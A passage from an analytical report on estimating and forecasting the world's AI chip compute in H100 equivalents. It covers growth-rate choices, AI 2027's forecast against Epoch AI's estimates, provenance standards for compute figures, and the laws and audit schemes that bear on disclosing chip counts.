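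The quantity error shrinks in relative terms if the forecaster adds expected purchases to the starting count instead of multiplying it by a growth factor. The first Trainium2 estimate was about 720,000 H100e too high, which would have put Amazon's holding at the end of 2025 at 3.2 million H100e instead of about 2.5 million. Suppose Amazon then bought 5 million H100e, bringing its true total to 7.5 million. Starting from 3.2 million, a forecaster who correctly predicted that the holding would triple would get about 9.7 million, while one who correctly predicted the purchases would get 8.2 million.

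The worst case is an error in only one of the two counts used to calculate growth. If the counts are a year apart and the earlier one is 1.8 times too high while the later one is right, true growth of 2.5 times a year looks like 1.4 times. Projecting that rate for four years gives about a tenth of the correct total, even though the projection starts from an accurate count.

### Choosing a growth rate

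Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You put it at 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the world would have about 2.4 billion H100e four years later at the higher rate and 780 million at the lower one, a threefold difference. After just over two years, the choice of rate changes the forecast more than a starting count that is 1.8 times too high.

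Both rates describe sales rather than the total stock, and they differ because they cover different years. The page with the higher rate begins by describing "total available computing capacity", but according to its method section, Epoch AI fitted the trend to the amount sold each quarter.

The difference comes mostly from 2023, when new capacity grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, total about 91,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023. Sales by Nvidia and Google, the only two companies in the data for both years, then grew about 2.8-fold by the last quarter of 2024.

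The 3.3 figure may also be slightly too high because the table includes chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI thinks this had little effect, because the missing companies made less than 10% of chips at that point. But in the January 2026 table they account for about 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, so some of the growth shown for that quarter came from adding them to the table.

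The 90% interval around the 3.3 runs from 2.7 to 4.1, which excludes the newer rate of 2.5. The interval reflects only the uncertainty about average past growth, so a forecaster who used it as a range for future growth would have been too confident.

For a forecast of the next year or two, 2.5 is the better choice, because there is no reason to expect another surge like the one in 2023. It also agrees with Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The world bought roughly 13 million H100e in 2025. If it bought 2.5 times as much in 2026, total capacity would grow 2.6 times, from 20 million to about 53 million.

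The rate could still change in either direction. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by July 2026.

Spending gives a partial check on the sales trend. The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the capacity hyperscalers can buy grows about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3), a little below the recent sales trend.

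Forecasters also need a growth rate that matches their question. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both rates held for two years, a forecast of agent capacity based on H100e would be too low by a factor of three.

A company's compute also can't grow faster than the world total indefinitely, because the company can't use more chips than exist. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would double their share in 2.5 years and have about 80% within five. Anyone who forecasts several companies separately should therefore check that the results don't add up to more than the world total.

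### The AI 2027 forecast against later estimates

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e that March to 100 million by December 2027. The table below compares the forecast's year-end figures with later estimates from Epoch AI. The first three Epoch AI figures are sums of its quarterly estimates from January 2026, and the fourth is its more recent total.

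| Date | AI 2027 | Epoch AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million (Nvidia and Google since 2022 only) | 2.5 |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million | 1.2 |
| March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million | 1.04 |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 0.9 |

AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because two errors offset each other. AI 2027 started 2025 with too many chips and expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.1 during the year, while Epoch AI's figures imply a factor of 2.9. If AI 2027 had started from 6.9 million and kept its own growth rate, it would have predicted about 14.6 million, which is 27% too low.

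The high starting count seems to come from non-Nvidia chips. AI 2027 estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, close to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's table. It then assumed that Nvidia had about 60% of the market, mainly because of Google's TPUs, and so put the total at 2 million. Epoch AI's table has only 190,000 H100e of TPUs. AMD, Amazon and Huawei are missing from the 2023 data, but they would have needed to sell about 700,000 H100e to make up the difference, which seems unlikely.

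The low growth rate came from limits on supply. AI 2027 projected that chip efficiency would grow 1.35x a year and chip production 1.65x. It predicted that advanced packaging and fast memory would hold production back. Suppliers had expanded both by a factor of about 2.5 in 2024, but their public plans pointed to growth of around 1.6x a year after that.

The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate than the one for the world. Adding the purchases that AI 2027 expected in 2025 to its starting figures gives about 3.5 million H100e for Microsoft, 4.0 million for Google, 2.7 million for Meta and 1.5 million for xAI. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 3.4 million, 5.0 million, 2.3 million and 0.6 million respectively. The forecast for xAI was almost 2.5 times as high as Epoch AI's figures imply.

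That forecast relied on xAI's announced plan to spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. AI 2027 divided this by an expected $23,000 per H100e to get 1.3 million. xAI may have spent less than it planned, or some of the servers may have arrived after the end of the year. A forecaster who treated the announcement as an intention would have allowed for both.

AI 2027's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 looks likely to be right. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year from 20 million, it will pass 100 million around September 2027. Even at AI 2027's average growth factor of 2.25, it would reach that number at the end of December. AI 2027 leaves out weaker chips such as the H20, but chips below its threshold account for less than 1 million H100e in Epoch AI's table.

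The result is closer if only running chips count. A one-quarter delay between sale and operation would move the date from September to December 2027, and a two-quarter delay to March 2028. AI 2027 refers to "available" compute but calculates it from chip production without a delay, so delivered chips are the fairer comparison.

This test compares two estimates that are not fully independent, because AI 2027 took its trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a disclosed count would be.

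### Musk's and Intel's targets

In July 2025 Elon Musk set a target of 50 million H100e in five years for xAI, now SpaceXAI. That was several times the whole world's stock at the time. To reach it from an estimated 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI would have to multiply its stock by about 2.6 each year, which is roughly how fast the world total has been growing. Starting from either end of the estimate's 90% interval changes the required rate only slightly, to between 2.6 and 2.7.

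SpaceXAI has been ahead of that pace so far. The 550,000 GPUs that Musk reported at Colossus 2 in September 2026 come to about 1.4 million H100e, and Colossus 1 adds about 300,000. From that total of 1.7 million, the company's compute would need to grow 2.4-fold each year. The total includes chips that SpaceXAI rents to other companies, among them all of Colossus 1, so the required rate is higher if the target covers only chips for its own models.

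Electricity is a bigger obstacle than the growth rate suggests. With GB200s, 50 million H100e would need about 41 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone. AI 2027 projected that data centers would need 550 watts per H100e by 2027, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, the total would be about 28 gigawatts, still more than 14 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 50 million target is best read as a sign that Musk intends to keep SpaceXAI's share of world compute at around 3 or 4%, if the world total grows 2.5 times a year.

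Intel's target covered only one year, so it should have been easier to meet. In late 2024, press reports citing supply-chain sources said Intel had cut its 2025 shipment target for Gaudi 3 chips from 300,000–350,000 to 200,000–250,000. Intel has not disclosed how many it sold, so outsiders cannot confirm whether it missed the target, or by how much. But its $361 million write-off of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025 suggests it had made chips it no longer expected to sell at their recorded value.

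Intel could decide how many chips to make, but its target depended on customers who could buy from Nvidia instead. Morgan Stanley's projection for Trainium2 turned out well. It was based on packaging capacity at TSMC, and Amazon was buying the chip for its own data centers. One success and one probable failure don't prove a rule, but it makes sense to trust a projection more when the buyer has already committed money and the factory has set aside capacity.

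### How many announced data centers get built

Longer-range forecasts often rely on announced data centers, some of which will open late or never. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes an International Energy Agency report covering 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. According to the report, electricity production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data center growth.

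If the 50 gigawatts include cooling and every site uses GB200s, they would support about 43 million H100e. A forecaster has to multiply this by the share of capacity that will be running on the date in question. A third would give 14 million and three quarters would give 32 million, so this share matters more than most details of the conversion.

Ed Zitron's figure that 33% of announced US data centers were under construction describes one moment, so it isn't a completion rate. Some of the other 67% will start later, and some of the sites under construction will finish late. To measure a completion rate, someone would have to list all the sites announced in a given year and check them again after their planned opening dates. A list made afterwards would tend to leave out projects that were quietly dropped.

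A successful project can still fall well short of its plan. Amazon planned to have 1 million Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated that it had about 714,000, or 71% of the plan. The site was still among the largest in the world, so this was a delay rather than a failure.

Delays can matter as much as cancellations when capacity is growing quickly. If planned capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and every site opens a year late, capacity on any given date is 60% below plan, the same shortfall as if companies had canceled 60% of the planned capacity. A six-month delay would leave it 37% below. Late sites do eventually open, so a delay postpones the date when capacity reaches a threshold, while a cancellation may mean that it never does.

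### Predicting another group's estimate

On a forecasting platform, people predict the answer to a question that someone will later settle, or resolve, from an agreed source. If a question asks how many H100e Google will own at the end of 2027, the agreed source will probably have to be a published estimate, because Google doesn't disclose the number. Forecasters are then predicting two things at once:

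published figure = true count × the estimator's error factor

Suppose a question had asked for Epoch AI's published count of Trainium2 chips on March 1, 2026. Amazon had disclosed 1.4 million on February 5, but Epoch AI did not lower its estimate of 2.5 million until March 23. The question would have resolved at 2.5 million, so a forecaster who answered 1.4 million would have lost despite being right about the number of chips.

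Predicting the next published figure can be easier than predicting the true count. A forecaster who starts from the latest published figure doesn't need to know whether it is right. If it is 30% too high and the method stays the same, the next one will probably be about 30% too high as well. The forecaster needs to estimate how much the true count will grow and whether the publisher will revise its method.

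In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's TPU capacity by 36%, although the number of chips Google had bought had not changed. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the increase equals four months of growth. A correction of that size could easily change the answer to a forecasting question about whether the published total will pass a threshold by a certain date.

A forecasting question can remove some of this uncertainty by naming the dataset, the row and the date on which it will be read, and by stating what happens if the publisher changes its unit. The published figure may still be wrong. A community forecast of 15 million H100e for Google would therefore be a prediction of the figure in Epoch AI's spreadsheet, and anyone who quotes it as a prediction about Google should also allow for error in Epoch's estimate.

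### Whether a rough number is better than none

People who publish uncertain estimates often argue that a rough number is better than none. Someone planning a power grid or setting export controls has to assume some quantity of chips, even if nobody writes it down. A written estimate is also easier to correct than a vague statement that a company has "a lot" of chips. When Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 count, readers could see that the existing estimate was far too high and which of its assumptions were wrong.

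The usual reply is that a precise-looking number makes readers overlook the uncertainty. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two, and Epoch warns in its sales table not to take the intervals for Huawei "too literally". Yet the same table gives the capacity of the Ascend 910Bs sold in each quarter of 2024 as 35,378.75 H100e, and someone who copies that figure will probably leave out the warning.

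Rounding would solve much of this problem. A forecast could give the count as "about 35,000, and perhaps as few as 27,000 or as many as 46,000", which conveys the same estimate without implying that the decimals are reliable. The more serious risk is that readers will use the number for a question it isn't suited to, and rounding would not prevent that.

A rough estimate is good enough if its likely error is too small to change the answer. The estimate for SpaceXAI is good enough to judge Musk's target, because the required growth rate is nearly the same across the whole interval. It is also good enough to rank SpaceXAI below Anthropic at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic, 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100e, does not overlap with the one for SpaceXAI.

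The same data don't show whether OpenAI used more compute than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.58 million for DeepMind, with an interval for DeepMind of 1.0 to 2.5 million. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI was ahead is only about 60%. It is more accurate to describe the two as too close to call than to rank OpenAI first, as a table sorted by median would.

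## What provenance standards require of a compute figure

To judge whether a chip count is good enough for a particular question, readers need to know its date, its unit, how it was produced and how far off it might be. Nobody seems to have written a standard for recording these details about chip counts, but web engineers, data companies, statisticians and intelligence agencies have written general standards that would apply.

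### Recording where a number came from

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a provenance model called PROV in 2013. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. An entity is a thing such as a dataset or a chart, and an activity is whatever creates or changes it. An agent is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for the activity.

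*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. From the chart's record, she can identify a government dataset, a list of regions, the step that combined the two, and Derek, who carried out that step for a chart company. She can then look for the mistake at each stage and knows whom to ask.

For Google's TPUs, a PROV record would trace the 3.73 million H100e figure back to the calculation that produced it, and from there to inputs such as Broadcom's reported revenue. Each input would need its own record.

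PROV also treats every revision as a new entity. A web page and each of its versions have separate records, so anyone who quotes the page can point to the version they saw. Epoch AI's April 2026 announcement now gives "over 70%" where journalists had read "over 60%". With a PROV record, readers could have seen that both versions existed and which one the news stories quoted.

But PROV does not require any statement of accuracy. A well-documented guess satisfies it as fully as a well-documented inventory.

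The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, proposed a more practical scheme in November 2023. Its *Data Provenance Standards* list eight kinds of information that should accompany a dataset: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier. According to the CDP Institute, the publisher must name the legal entity responsible for creating the data.

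Several of these fields suit chip counts. "Intended use" would include Epoch AI's advice not to use its ownership figures in financial analysis. "Legal rights" would record that Epoch AI lets anyone reproduce its data if they credit the source and authors, a condition that many copies of its figures don't meet.

The date field is less suitable for chip counts, which need both a publication date and, more importantly, the date they describe. For example, Epoch AI published its figure for Google in April 2026, but the figure describes the end of 2025.

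The standards body OASIS has taken over the work, through a committee whose chairs include people from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. OASIS wants to attach this information to databases, tables and even single columns. A compute table would need a label on every cell, because even a label on each column would be too coarse when a column headed "H100e" might contain an estimate for Google, a disclosed figure for Tesla and a target for SpaceXAI.

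### Revisions, sources and judgment

Government statisticians have long had to publish numbers that users can't check. The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, call for agencies to publish their sources, methods and procedures. The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics also calls for producers to announce release dates in advance, state how good their figures are, and explain the size, cause and effect of any revision.

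Epoch AI's changelog meets most of these requirements. When Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January 2026, it listed the assumptions it had changed and the effect on capacity, chip numbers and cost. A statistical office would normally also have announced the revision in advance, so that users didn't mistake it for growth.

Readers of US intelligence reports often can't see the evidence behind them. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources and describe whatever affects each source's credibility. Directive 203 requires them to separate evidence from their assumptions and judgments, and to explain how uncertain they are.

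Google's share of Nvidia's sales shows why that separation would be useful. Bloomberg estimates that Google accounts for 5.6% of Nvidia's total revenue, which is equivalent to about 6.4% of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI uses about 9% for 2025. It started from a rounded average of several analysts' estimates, lowered it because Bloomberg's latest figure was lower, then raised it because Nvidia's disclosures implied that large cloud companies were buying a growing share.

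These are reasonable judgments, and Epoch AI explains them in its methodology. But the table shows only the result, so a reader can't see that it is about 40% higher than the latest analyst estimate. Using 6.4% for the whole period would lower Google's total by only about 7%, since Nvidia chips account for just a quarter of its capacity.

Directive 203 also defines terms for likelihood, including "likely" (a probability of 55 to 80%) and "very likely" (80 to 95%). Analysts must state their confidence separately, which depends on how good the evidence is. For example, an analyst could write that Google very likely owned between 4.25 and 5.85 million H100e, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is moderate because no disclosure has ever confirmed or contradicted the estimate of Google's TPUs.

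The defined terms are less helpful for close comparisons. The chance that OpenAI used more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 60%, which counts as "likely" under the directive. Giving the percentage would be clearer.

### Grading the parts of a total

Most compute totals add disclosed figures to estimated ones. Banks have to do the same when they calculate their financed emissions, the greenhouse gases produced by the companies they lend to or invest in. Some of those companies report their emissions, and the bank has to estimate the rest.

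The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF) has banks score each emissions figure from 1 to 5. For listed companies, reported emissions score 1 if someone has verified them and 2 otherwise. Estimates score 2 if they are based on the company's energy use, 3 if based on its production, and 4 if based on its revenue. Cruder estimates based on industry averages score 5. The bank then publishes an average score, weighted by the money it has lent or invested.

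Applied to Google, the scheme might give a 4 to the TPU estimate, which starts from revenue, and a 5 to the estimate of Nvidia chips, which also relies on a rough market share. Weighted by capacity, the average is:

(3.73 × 4 + 1.23 × 5) ÷ 4.96 ≈ 4.2

A score of 4.2 would at least show readers that the total contains no disclosed counts. However, PCAF's quality ranking does not suit chip counts. It places estimates from physical evidence, such as energy use, above those from revenue. Yet revenue gave fairly good estimates of Nvidia's sales, while data center sites and electric power led to large overestimates for Trainium2 and Microsoft. Power worked well for CoreWeave, so neither kind of evidence is always better.

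An average score also doesn't show how much of a total is verified. A total that is half verified and half guesswork would score 3, the same as one made up entirely of middling estimates.

Publishing how much of a total comes from each kind of figure would be more informative. Of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, Amazon's count of Trainium2s and Tesla's statement of its training capacity cover about 1 million, or 5%. Most of the other owners' figures are estimates. The share is much higher for a total based on sales, because Jensen Huang's count of Hoppers and Blackwells covers up to 11.6 million H100e, more than half. Outsiders therefore know fairly well how many chips exist, but much less about who owns them.

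### A provenance record for Google's 5 million

The table below combines the requirements of these standards into one record for Epoch AI's estimate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What it measures | AI chips owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, including subsidiaries such as Waymo |
| Value | 4.98 million H100e, usually rounded to 5 million |
| Kind of figure | Estimated |
| Unit | H100e, based on dense 8-bit peak speed (16-bit for chips with no 8-bit mode) |
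| Chip state | Delivered |
| Number running | CANNOT BE FILLED |
| Number retired or broken | CANNOT BE FILLED |
| Date it describes | End of 2025 |
| Date published | April 6, 2026 |
| Inputs for TPUs (3.73 million H100e) | Broadcom's AI revenue (disclosed); Google's share, production costs, Broadcom's margin and the mix of TPU versions (estimated) |
| Names of the experts consulted on the TPU mix | CANNOT BE FILLED |
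| Inputs for Nvidia chips (1.23 million H100e) | Nvidia's revenue (disclosed); chip prices and Google's share (estimated) |
| Method | Divide spending by price for each type of chip, then multiply by its speed relative to an H100 |
| 90% interval | 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e, if the errors for TPUs and Nvidia chips are independent |
| Version | Uses the TPU model as revised on January 29, 2026 |
| Author | Epoch AI; You, Somala and Edelman for the underlying sales data |
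| Check against Google's records | CANNOT BE FILLED |

The experts' names may be the most important of the empty fields for anyone who wants to repeat the work, because Epoch AI relied on those experts for the mix of TPU versions. Other analysts can run Epoch AI's public code, but they can't find out who the experts were or how they knew the mix.

The ownership data tracks purchases, so it doesn't subtract retired chips. The total would still include a chip that Google bought in 2022 and has since scrapped, but it leaves out chips bought before 2022. These errors partly cancel, and both are probably small because older chips are slow and Google has bought so many new ones.

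One "disclosed" input, Nvidia's statement that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue, also contains an estimate. Nvidia often sells to server makers, so it has to work out which cloud company will end up with the chips. In its annual report, Nvidia describes revenue from these indirect customers as "an estimation" based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. The cloud share is therefore less certain than Nvidia's total revenue, even though Nvidia reports both.

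Google's share of the world total needs its own provenance record. When Epoch AI (2026) corrected its double count of Oracle's chips on April 15, Google's chip count stayed the same but its share rose from about 24% to 25%.

### Three publications against the same list

Anyone who publishes a compute figure could fill in most of this record. Epoch AI and the State of AI Report do so for many of their entries.

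Copies of a compute figure often omit its unit or source. For example, Ben's Bites' *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute* summarized a Financial Times article on Google's share as "~3.8M TPUs and 1.3M GPUs", although Epoch AI's figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), not chips. The web page *Google's AI Compute Duopoly* then gave the same numbers as chips "deployed across its data center footprint". The page's opening gives an owner, two numbers and a share, but no source.

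| Field | Epoch AI | State of AI Report | *Google's AI Compute Duopoly* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | H100e, defined | Nvidia GPUs, with an inconsistent definition | Chips, although the figures are in H100e |
| Chip state | Mostly delivered | Deployed, installing or announced | "Deployed", without evidence |
| Date described | End of each quarter | October 1, 2026 | None beside the figures |
| Source | Documented inputs and public code | Listed by entry | None beside the figures |
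| Range | 90% intervals for many figures | None | None |
| Revisions | Dated changelog | Notes on some entries | None beside the figures |
| Independent check | None | None | None |

The mistake about units was fairly harmless for TPUs. Google received roughly 2 million a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the physical count happens to be near 3.8 million. But someone who read 3.8 million as a chip count and converted it to H100e at the TPUv7's ratio would get about 8.9 million, more than twice the estimate.

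Epoch AI has the most complete record of the three, and it states how far off its first Trainium2 estimate was. Its weakness is that its pages are inconsistent. One answer in the Epoch AI FAQ still says that its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, while another explains how to display them. The FAQ also says that Epoch AI has no probability model for figures given without an interval. A reader who sees only the table could easily think that those figures are more certain than the others.

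Epoch AI's newer data on chip users comes closer to what PROV would require. Its first release, in September 2026, included Epoch AI's intervals and every intermediate quantity in each model, so a reader can find the step they disagree with.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* is better at showing what state chips are in. It cites a page of SpaceX's prospectus for one chip count at Colossus 2 and a post by Musk for a later count. The index omits numbers that companies have not disclosed.

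That policy makes individual entries more reliable but leaves the totals very incomplete. In July 2026 Air Street Press reported 460,904 deployed Hoppers in the index. Nvidia had shipped about 4 million outside China by the previous October, so the index covered fewer than 12% of them. Most of the missing chips presumably belong to large companies that publish no counts.

The index also describes its unit inconsistently. It says it counts Grace-Blackwell chips by die, but it counts a rack of 72 packages as 72 GPUs. Such a rack contains 144 dies, so the index is counting packages. A reader who took its figures as die counts would convert the 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 to about 700,000 H100e instead of 1.4 million. The Hopper chart is also supposed to count GPUs, but its figure for Tesla, 66,000, is in H100e.

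It also documents its revisions unevenly. In July, Air Street Press announced that deployed Grace-Blackwell GPUs had passed 100,000, reaching 100,128. It listed the AI company Mistral's 13,800-GPU cluster in France among the systems that had just gone live. The October edition lists the same cluster as "installing" and notes that nobody had confirmed it was operating. Without that cluster, the July total would have been about 86,000. The October entry gives the reason for the current label but doesn't mention that the cluster was previously counted as live.

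The State of AI Compute Index cites a "Prior State of AI Compute Index" as its source for the 752 A100s in Berzelius, a Swedish supercomputer. The number may be right, but a reader has to find the older edition to learn where it came from.

### What the law requires companies to report

Better records would help readers judge estimates, but only the companies can supply the actual counts. The main laws on AI and data centers require some reporting of electric power and training compute. Very little of what is reported is made public, and none of the laws described here requires a company to publish how many AI chips it has.

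In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closest. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies with very large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The order did not specify a number format, so this could have meant about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or half as many at 8 bits. The reports were for the government, not the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no similar federal reporting requirement seems to have replaced it.

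Listed companies still have to tell investors about anything material to their business in public filings, but US securities law doesn't specifically require a chip count. CoreWeave gave one in its prospectus because renting out GPUs is nearly its whole business, while a company as large as Microsoft can report its capital spending without one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, and all must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The law doesn't require them to publish how much training compute they used.

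The EU requires more under the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document the computing resources used to train a model and its known or estimated energy consumption, and give this documentation to regulators on request. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The Commission publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but the act keeps the technical details confidential.

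The total number of operations doesn't show how many chips a developer used. About 3,250 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and about 9,750 would do it in 30. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a more useful form, with fields for training time in both calendar days and chip-days. The regulator, though not the public, can divide chip-days by calendar days to get the average number of chips used in the training run, but this doesn't give the size of the company's whole fleet.

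A separate EU directive on energy efficiency covers data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, enough for only about 240 GB200s. Under rules adopted in 2024, their operators report installed power and electricity use to a European database. Entries for individual sites are confidential, so the public sees only aggregated results. Even the full entries would not show how many AI chips a site has, because the power could be for ordinary servers.

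China's Energy Conservation Law requires large energy users to report their consumption to the authorities each year. China's rules for public generative AI services require many providers to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. The registrations are public, but the rules don't require providers to report how many chips they use.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 788 quintillion operations per second as of mid-2025. That is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit operations. Without the number format and a list of what the ministry counted, the figure is hard to compare with Epoch AI's estimates.

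### Objections to fuller reporting

The most obvious objection to publishing exact counts is that they are trade secrets, which suppliers and rivals could exploit. Outsiders already estimate Google's holding to within about 20%, which limits how much publication would reveal, but an exact, current count would still be more useful to a competitor than that estimate.

Publishing the count a year late would remove much of its commercial value. If capacity grows 2.6 times a year, a year-old count covers less than 40% of the current fleet. The delay would also make the count less useful for policy, but researchers could still use it to test their old estimates, which they can rarely do now.

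The security objection to disclosure is strongest for detailed inventories, because a list of which chips are in which building would help a thief, a saboteur or a hostile government. A company-wide total reveals no locations, and satellite images already show where many of the largest sites are. A rival state might still learn something about national capacity from the total, but states with good intelligence services probably have their own estimates.

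Cost seems a weaker objection for large companies. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips already needs a register of them for its accounts, maintenance and insurance. Agreeing on definitions and checking the register would cost more than counting the chips. A reporting threshold well above the EU's 500 kilowatts would exempt small data centers.

A confidential audit that published only totals would answer much of the concern about secrecy. The auditor and the company would first agree on a date, a list of chip types and a definition of "running". The company would hand over its register of chips. The auditor would pick entries at random and go to see whether those chips existed, and would also pick chips in the data center and look for them in the register. Comparing the register with the sellers' delivery records would help catch chips the company had left out.

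The physical checks would not have to be numerous. If 1% of the entries in a register were false, the chance that 300 random checks would find none of them is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

This is true whether the company has 100,000 chips or 5 million. In practice chips come in servers and racks, so an auditor would sample from many sites instead of checking 300 chips in one room.

Official statisticians already collect data from companies and publish totals. The UN principles require them to keep each company's data confidential and use it only for statistics. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry organization, does something similar with its members' chip sales.

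A published total can still reveal one company's holding if it covers too few companies. Suppose the five hyperscalers published a combined total of 14.2 million H100e. Microsoft could subtract its own 3.4 million and learn that the other four had 10.8 million. To isolate Google's share, it would also have to estimate the holdings of Amazon, Meta and Oracle. If each of those estimates was uncertain by 20%, and their errors were independent, Microsoft could determine Google's holding only to within about 0.7 million, which is about as narrow as Epoch AI's public interval already is.

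Publishing a total for TPUs alone would be much riskier, because if Google and Anthropic were the only owners, each could subtract its own chips to find the other's exact count. An auditor would have to combine TPUs with other chips before publishing. This would protect both companies but leave the largest untested estimate in Epoch AI's data without a direct check.
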